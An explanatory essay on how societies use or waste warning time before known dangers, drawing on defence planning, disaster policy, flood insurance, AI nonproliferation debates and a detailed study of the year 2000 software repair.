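# How societies have used or wasted warning time before known risks

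## What warning time is and how to tell whether it was used

Warning time is the period between a credible warning of a specific danger and the danger's arrival. Defence planners use the term for the interval before an attack, but there can also be warning of floods, epidemics and software faults. Programmers knew decades ahead that many computers would misread the year 2000, and chemists warned that certain gases would destroy ozone about ten years before anyone reported the hole over Antarctica. Sometimes people lengthen the interval by deliberately delaying the danger, with a treaty, an export restriction or a decision to hold back a product. The warning time gained this way is called bought time.

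*Deterrence through denial* (Dibb and Brabin-Smith, 2021), a paper by two former senior officials of Australia's defence department, divides military warning into phases. Political warning is a rise in tension between states that makes the use of force possible. Strategic warning comes when an enemy builds forces that fit a plan to use them, and tactical warning when the first units move. For most of the past half-century, Australian planners assumed they would have at least ten years' notice of a major attack. They reasoned that an invader would need ships, aircraft and transportable forces that no country in the region had, that nobody could acquire these in secret, and that learning to use them together would take many years. Dibb and Brabin-Smith expect little or no warning of attacks that can be prepared quickly and out of sight, such as a cyberattack on a power grid.

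A government that expects plenty of notice may also let its defences run down. In 1919 the British Cabinet adopted the Ten Year Rule, which assumed that the country would have ten years' warning of a major war. Australia's Chief of Army said in a speech published by the Australian Army (2026) that sharp defence cuts followed through the 1920s. The Cabinet dropped the rule in 1932, as militarism revived in Asia and then in Europe, but found that rebuilding a military was much harder than shrinking it. When war came seven years later, Britain was badly underprepared. The Chief of Army saw the same pattern in Australia, where defence investment fell to historic lows after a 1986 review promised at least ten years' notice of any regional threat. Britain's actual warning came in the early 1930s, so it had nearer seven years to prepare than the ten it had assumed, and it started with forces that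 the assumption had helped to shrink.

### From a warning to working protection

How productively a society used warning time depends on how much protection it had when the danger arrived that it would not have had without the extra time, minus anything an opponent gained in the same period. Getting that protection takes several steps. Somebody has to give a credible warning, a body with the authority to act has to decide to do so, and someone has to fund the work. Workers then have to finish the job, install the result where the danger will strike, and keep it usable until then.

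The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction has a similar idea in its official definition, *Early warning system*, which lists four elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. A failure in any one of them could make the whole system fail. Many of the ways to waste warning time fall under preparedness, so it helps to split that element into decision, money, work, installation and upkeep.

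A warning can fail because it is too vague to act on. Monnier, Benett and colleagues write in *Warning Without Response* that systems for predicting armed conflict may detect the first violence without showing its cause, which leaves officials unsure what to do. They add that even robust systems rarely lead to timely political action. This gap between warning and action is called the "warning-response problem", as in George and Holl's (1997) *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*.

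Australian planners treated the decision to act on a warning as a separate step, and one that might not happen. In a classified 1983 paper, they wrote that the country's defence posture relied both on warning time and on the government using it to expand the forces, which was "not without risks". The political scientist Richard Betts, whom Dibb and Brabin-Smith cite, traces most surprise attacks to failures at this step. Someone had usually given warning, but political leaders did not believe it or did not react fast enough.

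Funding a defence does not ensure that it will be ready in time. Every defence has a lead time, the interval from the decision to build it until it works where people need it. If the lead time is longer than the warning time that remains, the defence will come too late. Repair capacity, the rate at which people and institutions can finish protective work, sets another limit. A team that finds fifty flaws a week and fixes five adds forty-five to its backlog each week. Monnier and colleagues describe places where the gap between warning and response is purely logistical, because the capacity to respond quickly does not exist.

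Finished goods can then fail to reach the places where they are needed. A vaccine may stay in a national depot because there are too few nurses to give it, or a software firm may publish a fix that its customers never install. Preparations also need upkeep, the continuing money and attention that keep them usable. Upkeep is easy to forget during years in which nothing happens, even as drugs pass their expiry dates and the people who know the plan retire.

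If any link breaks completely, people gain nothing from the extra time, however well they did at the other links. Most breaks are partial, and in those cases the slowest link limits how much people gain, so more effort at the other links is wasted.

### Counting the gain

Whether anyone used the time comes down to a subtraction:

*Net gain = protection with the extra time − protection without it − what an opponent gained meanwhile*

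The three quantities need a common unit, such as plants secured or people vaccinated. The sum does not include money spent. For bought time, "protection without it" means the protection that would have existed on the date the danger would otherwise have struck. For a warning that simply came early, it means the protection that would have existed without the warning. The opponent's gain is zero where nobody is working against the defence, as with a date fault in software, but an enemy air force or a criminal group has the same extra months as the defender.

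In an invented example of the subtraction, a country has 100 water plants whose pumps share a software flaw, and a tool for attacking them would be widely available in six months. A restriction delays the tool's spread until month 18, which adds twelve months. Without the restriction, 20 plants would have had a working repair by month 6.

Suppose first that engineers work steadily and have repaired 70 plants by month 18. Meanwhile, attackers have found a way around the repair at 15 of them. The country is 35 plants better off than it would have been.

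Now suppose the government spends five times as much. It buys repair kits for all 100 plants within weeks, but the country has only a few engineers who can fit them. By month 18, 30 plants have a kit fitted and the other 70 kits are in a warehouse. Attackers have found a way round 10 of the fitted kits. That leaves 20 plants safe, as many as if the tool had come out in month 6 and nobody had bought anything extra.

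The result can also be negative, as it was on a larger scale under the Ten Year Rule. If plant managers hear of the restriction and put off planned repairs, the country may reach month 18 with fewer plants secured than it would have had in month 6.

| Invented case | Repaired by month 18 | Repaired by month 6 without the delay | Repairs that attackers learned to defeat | Net gain in plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
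| Steady repair | 70 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Heavy spending, few fitters | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Managers postpone repairs | 15 | 20 | 5 | −10 |

Twelve months without attacks are worth something, but the sum excludes them because the country gets them in every row of the table, however the time is used.

### Why the judgement is hard

All the numbers are known for the invented country. For a real one, the level of protection without the extra time is unknown because it is a counterfactual, which nobody can observe. Monnier and colleagues cite a 2024 International Monetary Fund paper that estimated the return on a dollar of conflict prevention at 26 to 75 dollars in countries yet to experience conflict, and as high as 103 dollars in countries already affected. Nobody can check such figures against wars that did not happen, so their reliability depends on the assumptions made about those wars.

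Investigators have only weak substitutes. They can compare places that prepared with places that faced the same danger and did little, but the places are seldom alike in other respects. They can also measure how fast the work was going before the delay and project that rate forward. The projection matters because people readily credit a delay with work that was already under way. In the steady case above, an official who attributed all 70 repaired plants to the restriction would be including 20 that would have been repaired without it.

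A subtler version of the same mistake is to credit an emergency programme with repairs that would have happened anyway. Suppose plants were already routinely replacing two old pumps a month. Then 24 of the 50 additional repairs would have happened during the twelve months without the programme. Those 24 count as a benefit of the delay, because the attack tool would otherwise have arrived before them, but not as a benefit of the programme. A delay can therefore be worth having even when the money spent during it was not worth spending.

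Memory also distorts the record, because people remember well-known cases for how they ended. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* lists warnings that did not lead to effective action: the August 2001 briefing to the US president, the signals about Hamas before October 2023, Crimea in 2014, COVID-19, and the Afghan collapse of 2021. All of them preceded disasters, and a list like this cannot show how often officials heeded a warning, or how often they ignored one that turned out to be wrong. When prevention works, the danger can look as if it was never real, an effect called the prevention paradox.

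The Ten Year Rule is difficult to use as evidence for the same reason. Australia's Chief of Army connected it with Dunkirk, where the British army had to escape from France in 1940, but the evacuation alone cannot show how much of the trouble came from the 1920s and how much from the seven years after 1932. Tanks bought in 1922 would have been of little use at Dunkirk. The cuts did more damage if they also closed factories and scattered skilled workers whom Britain needed after 1932.

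### Why the question now concerns AI

Governments and companies can delay the spread of a dangerous AI capability, though probably not for long. Policies that aim to keep such a capability out of most hands are called nonproliferation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists three ways to keep these capabilities from terrorists. States can track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, protect the weights of the best models (the learned numbers that make a model work) from theft, and encourage companies to build in measures that detect and block malicious use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also count as nonproliferation licences to build powerful AI and bans on open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of these models, so nobody can withdraw them.

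Resilience is a society's ability to withstand an attack or accident, rather than to stop others from obtaining the means to cause one. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make this distinction by taking as given what AI can do and who has it, then looking for ways to reduce the harm. For example, a company can protect itself against criminals who use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails by training its staff to recognise the emails and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. Bernardi and colleagues call such measures adaptation and use resilience to mean a society's capacity to adapt. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (2025)* discusses a further ambiguity in the word, since coping with a shock can mean preserving the old arrangements or changing them.

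Restrictions on AI do not fully work, partly because any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. Training GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, according to figures Bernardi and colleagues collected. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Model weights can also be leaked, as when Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

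Testers have measured how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones in the skills useful for cyberattacks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model of June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. CAISI, its American counterpart, found that the same model's cyber skills matched those of a closed model from February 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in October 2026 at six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3, on the research group's own index. The groups use different tests, so the higher figure in October does not show that the gap has widened again. Not all of the lag is time gained through restrictions, because developers of open models need some months to catch up even without them.

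In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner named this interval the adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, or when the best AI models reach it, and ends when the capability becomes widely available. The buffer is therefore warning time for one capability, and Toner describes two ways to lengthen it. One is to delay wide availability, which produces bought time. The other is to forecast the capability sooner, which starts the buffer earlier without delaying wide availability.

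Toner, Hendrycks and his co-authors, and Kapoor and Narayanan disagree about how far to rely on restrictions, but on any of their views, a buffer of months makes it important to know how long each defence takes to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that if nonproliferation gains a few months at most, the urgent task is to prepare for its failure. Toner's examples of preparation include stockpiles of protective equipment and a universal flu vaccine. A country might stockpile masks within such a buffer, but it could hardly develop the vaccine in that time if researchers began only when the best models acquired the dangerous skill. For slow defences, an early forecast may therefore help more than a few months' delay. For AI that helps novices make known pathogens, Toner judged the forecast already clear enough that the buffer had begun.

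## Why some warnings are acted on and others neglected

In *Warning about war*, the political scientist Christoph Meyer and his colleagues De Franco and Otto question the common explanation that warnings are neglected because leaders ignore experts who speak clearly. They studied warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, and how the American, British and German governments and three international organisations received them. In the concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), they argue that earlier researchers counted too many warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. Most analysts writing about a foreign country either did not make clear that they were giving a warning or hedged it so heavily that a reader could miss it.

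Officials also discount clear warnings, and Meyer's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) explains why. Senior officials hear warnings all the time, usually attached to a request for money, and they learn to ask what the warner stands to gain. They also judge a new danger by the last one they remember. European officials had planned for influenza, and many in Britain remembered accusations that the country had overreacted to the mild swine flu of 2009. Leaders in many Asian countries remembered deadlier viruses. The warners officials listened to tended to have their trust, a good record and some willingness to risk their careers. Meyer adds that a warning should include something the official can do today, and that governments should make clear who is responsible for acting on it.

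Some specialists place less of the responsibility on the warner. Bronning and Stenslie, discussed in the CIA's *Review Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025), imply that an intelligence service must detect a threat and alert its government, but has only a limited duty to persuade it.

Governments also overreact to warnings, so more warning is not always better. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, compared six cases, among them the attacks of September 11, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the response to swine flu. He hypothesizes that three causes can lead a government to either overreact or underreact: it learned the wrong lesson from an earlier incident, it left the decision to an office that deals with only one kind of threat, or its leaders already wanted a particular outcome. Six pilot cases cannot establish these hypotheses.

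Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins study why organisations fail to prevent disasters they could have foreseen, which they call predictable surprises. According to American City & County's *EXTRA, EXTRA/Predicting the predictable surprise*, their book uses September 11 and the collapse of the energy company Enron to illustrate cognitive, organisational and political biases. Both examples are disasters, so they have the same limit as The Cipher Brief's list of failed warnings. West, in *Best In Brief*, summarises their advice to leaders as recognising a threat, ranking it against others and mobilising people to act. Meyer (2016) warns that people who know the outcome overestimate what anyone could have known beforehand. Many early warnings of the Rwandan genocide, for example, lacked detail or credibility on closer reading, though writers have described them as plentiful and good.

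### What voters reward

A leader who believes a warning may still gain nothing by acting on it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They used federal spending records for more than 3,000 counties and sorted the disaster programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They then added figures for storm, flood and earthquake damage, and estimated an equation of this form:

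*Vote share of the president's party = county effect + election effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share*

Damage and spending are logarithms of dollars per resident over the three years before the election. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the election effect removes the effect of the national mood. *b* and *c* therefore show whether the president's party did better than usual in a county after higher than usual spending there.

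Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per resident was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the incumbent party's vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimate for preparedness spending was slightly negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that an extra dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle, and about $15 over the life of the investment, after allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. The standard error of the $15 estimate implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average across projects, and the next project funded would probably save less. Birkland, in *Lessons of Disaster*, cites a separate 2005 estimate of $4 in benefits per dollar. Even at that lower figure, preparedness returned several times its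 cost, but from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of only $195 million a year on it, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

Healy and Malhotra also tried to find out why voters behaved this way. Forgetfulness did not fit, since spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters also did not reward large projects, or projects that began and ended within one president's term. They rewarded money paid directly to individuals, but not relief that went to a whole community, such as debris removal. Almost all preparedness spending is of this collective kind, so the data cannot show whether people would reward preparedness that reached them personally.

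This pattern has exceptions. The government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the president's party still lost heavily in the next two elections. After September 11, the government spent freely on airport security, a form of preparedness that every passenger sees. Healy and Malhotra also found that the vote shifted 1.9% more toward the Democrats in counties with Project Impact, a late-1990s programme that gave 57 communities grants to prepare for disasters and involved local businesses and leaders. They call this result only suggestive because those counties may have differed in other ways.

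Voters who reward disaster response more than prevention may not be myopic. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) is a theoretical paper meant to help researchers identify irrational voting, which is hard to infer from election results. A voter can learn something about a government's competence from how it handles a flood, but very little from a levee that no flood has reached. Politicians have the same incentive to favor response over prevention whether or not voters are myopic.

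### Disasters that change policy, and many that do not

If voters and officials undervalue preparation in quiet times, a disaster might lead them to take it more seriously. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland made the idea precise enough to study, and in *After Disaster* he examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Birkland defines a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, harmful or a sign of possible harm, concentrated on a place or group, and known to officials and the public at almost the same time. For a short time after such an event, others will listen to advocates who already have a proposal. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for example, broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to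 the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because many change nothing. The attention they draw may lead only to a fight over what the problem is, as after school shootings, or to a law that puts more money into existing programmes. DeLeo, Birkland and their colleagues argue that COVID-19 fits the definition badly because experts had expected a pandemic and it spread over months and across the world. A danger that builds up slowly may therefore never cause the moment of shared alarm that advocates are waiting for.

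*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared disasters in 85 countries in 2007–2011 with each country's own long-run average. It found no link between unusually frequent or severe disasters and the progress countries reported on reducing disaster risk in 2011–2015. Chile and Japan both suffered losses far above their averages, yet Chile reported the second-largest improvement and Japan reported none. The measure of progress was crude, because governments scored themselves on a five-point scale, and a country may change local practice without changing national policy. The result counts against a simple rule that bigger disasters bring bigger reforms, but not against Birkland's narrower claim that some disasters make reform possible.

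Even when reform comes, it tends to focus more on relief after the next disaster than on reducing the damage beforehand. Birkland found that people lose interest in reducing future damage once rebuilding is under way, although that is the best time to do it. From 1988 to mid-1996, federal spending on the main programme for reducing future damage was less than 2% of spending on general disaster relief, and communities could get the money only after they had suffered a disaster.

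### How quickly precaution decays

After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees. The work was due to be completed in 1978, but officials moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and Katrina struck in 2005, before it was finished. Concern faded again after Katrina, according to surveys that Healy and Malhotra cite. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second survey asked only for a top concern, which explains some of the drop but hardly all of it. Health budgets follow a similar course after outbreaks.

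Flood insurance gives a better record of how people abandon precautions over time, because households must renew it every year. It is a precaution that people can easily drop, although it pays for damage instead of preventing it. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) tracked new policies from 2001 to 2009 in the federal programme, the main source of American flood cover. Half of new buyers let their policies lapse within two to four years.

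| Year of purchase | New policies | Still in force after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 841,000 | 73% | 49% | 39% |
| 2003 | 1,186,000 | 77% | 65% | 57% |
| 2006 | 1,299,000 | 73% | 59% | 48% |

The fright of Katrina led many people to buy insurance. The total number of policies rose by 14.3% in the following year, compared with no more than 4% in other years. But these new buyers dropped their cover sooner than new buyers in 2003 had.

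Some of the lapses happened because people moved house, which ends the policy, but moving cannot explain all of them. About 16% of Americans had changed home in the previous year, while 27% of the 2001 buyers dropped their policies within a year. Cost is another possible reason. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues also suspect that some people decide a flood is too unlikely to worry about. Lapse rates were about the same inside and outside the official high-risk zones, even though many homeowners inside them must have insurance to get a mortgage. Banks ask for proof when they grant the loan and may not check again.

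Resources' *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* is less gloomy, reporting that close to 30% of the single-family policies in force in 2012 were more than six years old. Both findings can be true because people who keep their cover for decades appear in every annual count, while those who drop it quickly appear in only one or two. A count of current policies therefore includes a larger share of long-term holders than a count of new buyers. A minority keeps up its precautions for years, and most of the rest need a reason to renew. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues propose multi-year contracts tied to the house rather than the owner, which would remove the yearly decision.

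### The prevention paradox

Precautions can also decay because they work. People usually judge a danger by the harm they see, and that depends on two things:

*Harm seen = harm the danger would have done × share of it that protection failed to stop*

The better the defences against a storm, the weaker the storm looks afterwards. If a severe storm would flood 1,000 houses and defences keep 99% of them dry, ten houses flood, the same number as in a weak storm that could reach only ten houses even without defences. Residents who see only the result cannot tell the two storms apart. They may decide that the defences were a waste and stop paying for them, so the next severe storm floods far more houses. Relief does not have this problem, because people who receive a cheque know what they would have had without it. The problem is called the "prevention paradox", but in public health the term also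 has an older meaning, from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose: a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering each person in it very little.

Project Impact may be an example. The Bush administration cancelled the programme as ineffective in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck near Seattle. Seattle, which had taken part, suffered little damage, and supporters credited the programme. But it was new, and they had little firm evidence that the damage would have been worse without it. Attempts in Congress to restore $25 million of funding failed. Birkland suggests that the programme was easy to end because it was an agency director's initiative, had no basis in law and had few local advocates.

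The same ambiguity can protect people who raised a false alarm from blame, since they can always say that their precautions averted the harm. In 2009 the World Health Organization judged the spread of swine flu correctly but was slow to recognise and say that the virus was no deadlier than ordinary flu. Many countries overreacted as a result, but their preparations do not explain why the virus was mild. Investigators can sometimes tell successful prevention from a false alarm by comparing places that prepared with places that did not, or by testing whether an unprotected system fails.

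### Candidate predictors

These findings suggest several conditions under which people might use warning time well. Other conditions follow from the limits that repair capacity and opponents place on any defence. All of them are hypotheses until someone tests them against what happened with particular dangers. Each condition needs a sign that an observer could look for before the danger arrives, because a condition that people can recognise only afterwards would invite hindsight bias.

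1. A fixed date. Everyone involved can name the day the danger will arrive, and no official can postpone it. The date appears in contracts and work plans.
2. A test that shows when the work is done. Two inspectors who check the same repair separately would agree on whether it passes.
3. A named owner with money. A particular person or office has the duty to act, and a budget line for doing so exists before the emergency.
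4. Enough repair capacity. Workers finish repairs faster than others find new faults, so the backlog shrinks from month to month.
5. Affordable substitutes. People who must give up or replace something dangerous can buy an alternative that does the same job, at a price they will pay.
6. Assured upkeep. Funding runs past the next election or budget, protection renews unless someone cancels it, and staff replace expired stock and hold regular drills.
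7. No opponent using the same time. Nobody is working to defeat the defence, or the defenders' measured progress outpaces the opponent's over the same months.

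## A fixed deadline and a repair that could be tested: the year 2000 software problem

The year 2000 software problem, often shortened to Y2K, met most of these conditions. Nobody could move the date, technicians could test whether a repair worked, and no opponent was trying to undo it. If people wasted even this warning, there would be little hope for harder cases. Most owners of the faulty software ignored the problem for decades, then fixed it within a few years. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about how much of the repair work was necessary.

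### How the fault worked

Programmers used to store years as two digits, such as 99 for 1999, because computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s. According to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, programmers expected the problem to disappear as owners updated their machines and software. Many owners kept the old programs instead. Joel Willemssen of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, testified in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999) that many federal systems were 20 to 25 years old.

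Two digits work as long as every date falls in the same century. Suppose a pension program finds the age of someone born in 1935 by subtracting one year from the other:

*In 1999: 99 − 35 = 64*

*In 2000: 00 − 35 = −35*

In 2000, a program that stores years as two digits calculates the age of a pensioner born in 1935 as minus 35 instead of 65. A program that cannot handle a negative age may stop. One that ignores the minus sign keeps running, treats the pensioner as a 35-year-old and refuses the pension. This second error is harder to notice, and the program may pass the wrong age on to other systems.

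Comparisons between dates fail in the same way. A program running in 1999 treats a bank card that expires in "00" as having expired 99 years earlier. Some failures were therefore due before 2000, in programs that processed dates in or after that year.

People also worried about the microchips built into lifts, power stations and medical equipment. Some of these chips kept track of the date, and it was hard to find out which.

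### How people repaired it

The first step was an inventory. The Defense Department did not know how many critical systems it had, according to the Senate Special Committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), and many companies found that they had no inventory or an inaccurate one. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems, told Slate that a single company sometimes stored and processed dates in hundreds of different ways. Some government applications had millions of lines of code, and programmers had to examine every line.

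For each system, the owner then chose among several repairs. The most thorough was to expand the year field, storing 1999 in place of 99. Programmers had to rewrite all the stored records and change every program that read them. If they missed a program, it would still read the year as two digits instead of four and misread the record.

A cheaper method, called windowing, left the stored data unchanged and added a rule for interpreting it. With a "pivot year" of 30, for example, the program reads 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999, and 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. The pensioner's age is then 2000 − 1935, or 65. But the program would read a birth year of 1925 as 2025, and it will misread new dates from 2030 on. Two programs with different pivots can also interpret the same digits differently. A program with a pivot of 30 reads "40" as 1940, while one with a pivot of 50 reads it as 2040.

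Owners could also replace a system or do without it. In February 1999, agencies were repairing 966 of the 1,354 critical systems that were not yet ready, replacing 270 and retiring 118, according to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 1999). Some organisations, mostly outside the United States, set their clocks back, which postponed the fault without removing it.

To test a repair, technicians could copy the system, set the copy's clock to the last minutes of 1999, let it pass midnight, run a normal job such as a payroll, and compare the output with the right answer. They also had to test 29 February 2000, because years ending in 00 are usually not leap years but 2000 was. Louisiana's system for checking who qualified for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, rejected that date and was out of service for about ten hours.

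Technicians could also set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of the software to see what would happen without the repair. People preparing for floods or epidemics cannot observe the disaster in advance in this way.

Being able to test repairs helped only if someone carried out the tests. At the end of 1998, the health department reported that 54 outside systems critical to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, were ready. Willemssen told Congress that independent contractors had checked them and found that none was. Repairs could also introduce new faults. In Milwaukee, a telephone company updated its directory software for 2000 and then printed government listings with so many errors that it had to reprint them.

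### The lost years

Programmers had known about the fault for a long time. In a comment on *Y2K*, an essay the Australian economist John Quiggin wrote 25 years after the date, one programmer recalled that the subject came up soon after he started work in the late 1980s. Developers did nothing about it, he wrote, even when overhauling old programs or writing new ones. The fixed date did not make anyone start early, because while it was still ten years away, any manager could leave the cost to a successor.

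The US government began to act on the problem in 1996. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study and urged President Clinton to appoint someone to direct the work, and a House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing that April. But agencies spent only about $72 million on the problem in the 1996 budget year, less than 1% of what they eventually expected to spend. In February 1998, 23 months before the deadline, Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by John Koskinen.

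Companies were slow too. As late as February 1999, the Senate Special Committee complained that many boards considered Y2K a technical matter that did not need their attention.

### How officials forced the pace

In the spring of 1997, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) began requiring quarterly progress reports from agencies. This achieved little at first. *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (Ferris, 1997) reported that no agency had told the OMB it was behind, although only 21% of critical systems were ready. The Social Security Administration had 71% of its systems ready. All agencies had the same deadline, so the date alone cannot explain its lead.

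The OMB then stopped relying on agencies to judge themselves. In its next report it sorted the 24 largest agencies into three groups: four had not shown enough progress, twelve had made some but still gave cause for concern, and eight seemed on course. It later required monthly reports from the first two groups. The House subcommittee gave agencies letter grades, and the Department of Energy said the grades got its senior managers' attention. Route Fifty's *As SBA finishes date code work, OMB lauds federal 2000 progress* (1998) reported that the government as a whole received a D in August 1998 and another that autumn. The government's final grade was a B+.

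The OMB also moved up its own target for putting repaired systems into use, from November 1999 to March 1999. Only 13 of the 24 agencies met it, but the others still had nine months to finish before 2000.

Regulators used disclosure rules to put pressure on private companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reminded listed companies, investment firms and local governments issuing bonds that its anti-fraud rules applied to their statements to investors about Y2K. It also took action against brokers that did not report how ready they were.

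Other companies kept quiet for fear of being sued. A manufacturer that told customers its product was safe might be liable if it was wrong, and competitors that compared test results might be accused of collusion. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited companies' liability for statements made in good faith and eased some concerns about competition law, so firms could learn from each other's tests. A second law, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits over failures.

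Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency money, and the government let agencies rehire retired staff without the usual financial penalty. Some of these retirees were needed to work on old systems that used obsolete programming languages.

Most other countries started later. When the United Nations brought together national Y2K coordinators in December 1998, about 120 countries sent delegates, and Koskinen thought half of them were not sure why they were there. More than 170 countries took part in the second meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had a serious national programme. Between the two meetings, the UN and the World Bank set up the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which sent coordinators a bulletin of repair methods and test results about every ten days.

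### How fast the work went

The percentages below come from agencies' reports to the OMB. GAO auditors compiled most of them, and GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) gives the cost estimates up to May 1999.

| Date of figures | Critical federal systems reported ready | Estimated total federal cost |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% | $2.8 billion |
| August 1997 | 19% | $3.8 billion |
| November 1997 | 27% | $3.9 billion |
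| February 1998 | 35% | $4.7 billion |
| May 1998 | 40% | $5.0 billion |
| August 1998 | 50% | $6.3 billion |
| November 1998 | 61% | $7.2 billion |
| February 1999 | 79% | $7.5 billion |
| March 1999 | 92% | – |
| May 1999 | 93% | $8.7 billion |
| September 1999 | 97% (without Defense) | $8.34 billion |
| December 1999 | 99.9% | $8.38 billion |

The May 1999 figure is from a later OMB report, and the September figure is from Computerworld's *97% Critical US Gov't Systems Y2K Compliant*. OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999) gives the last two costs and the final count, 6,167 of 6,175 systems. Costs seem to fall after May 1999 only because OMB left out some items that agencies had included.

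The percentages exaggerate the speed of the work in some periods, because the list of critical systems kept changing. According to White House figures, it grew from 7,649 in May 1997 to 8,589 that November. This growth probably explains the dip in August. The list then shrank, and by May 1998 GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* counted 2,914 ready systems out of 7,336. The share had risen by 13 points in six months, but measured against November's longer list, it would have risen by only seven. Agencies could shorten the list by retiring or merging systems, or by deciding that some were not critical. They probably did not hide many broken systems by reclassifying them, since by December 1999 they reported that over 97% of their non-critical systems were also ready.

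In June 1998, Nextgov's *GAO: Systems will miss Y2K deadline* (1998) reported Willemssen's warning that many agencies would miss the March target at their current pace. Projecting that pace forward also gives a rough estimate of what the later push achieved. Agencies had added 618 ready systems in the six months to May 1998, or 103 a month. At that rate they would have had about 4,900 ready on 1 January 2000, leaving a fifth of the final list unrepaired, but only eight systems were left. The extra 1,200 or so systems were not all due to the grades, the money and the new council, because repair tools were improving and agencies would probably have hurried anyway as the date approached. On the other hand, officials were already putting some pressure on agencies before May 1998, so the earlier pace may itself partly reflect official pressure.

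### What it cost

Nobody knows what the repair cost. Nine of the 24 largest federal agencies told GAO that they had not separately tracked their actual Y2K spending up to 1998. The health department's estimate rose from $91 million to $1.1 billion in just over two years. The federal total also leaves out replacements that agencies would have made anyway, and the federal share of repairs to state systems.

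The Senate Special Committee collected several estimates of the cost to the whole United States: about $100 billion from the Commerce Department, $134 billion from the research firm IDC, and $150 billion to $225 billion from Gartner, another research firm. IDC estimated the worldwide cost at $320 billion, and a *Newsweek* journalist estimated it at $500 billion. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) put private spending worldwide at $200 billion. Organisations had no common method, and many assumed a dollar per line of code. They also disagreed about what to count. For example, a company that bought new computers in 1998 instead of 2001 had brought forward a purchase, so only part of the price was a cost of Y2K.

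Agencies also put off other computer projects, including security work, to free staff for the date repair. None of these figures include the effects of those delays.

### The case that much of it was unnecessary

Quiggin was one of a few sceptics before 2000, and he still thinks most organisations should have waited. He makes an exception for critical systems that depended on exact dates. For other systems, he argues, the date fault deserved no more attention than other everyday bugs, and the best policy was usually to "fix on failure". He sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, and was told to check whether even its microwave ovens were compliant.

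His argument comes down to a comparison of costs. Checking in advance is worthwhile when:

*Cost of a check < chance that the check finds a serious fault × cost of letting that fault cause a failure*

Whether an embedded microchip was worth checking depended partly on how likely it was to fail. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of these chips to fail. At 2%, a check was worthwhile if the failure would cost more than 50 times as much as the check. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had lowered the expected rate to 0.001%, so the failure would have to cost more than 100,000 times as much. Most chips were not worth checking at that rate, but people learned the rate only by testing chips. They could have learned it from far fewer tests if they had shared the results sooner.

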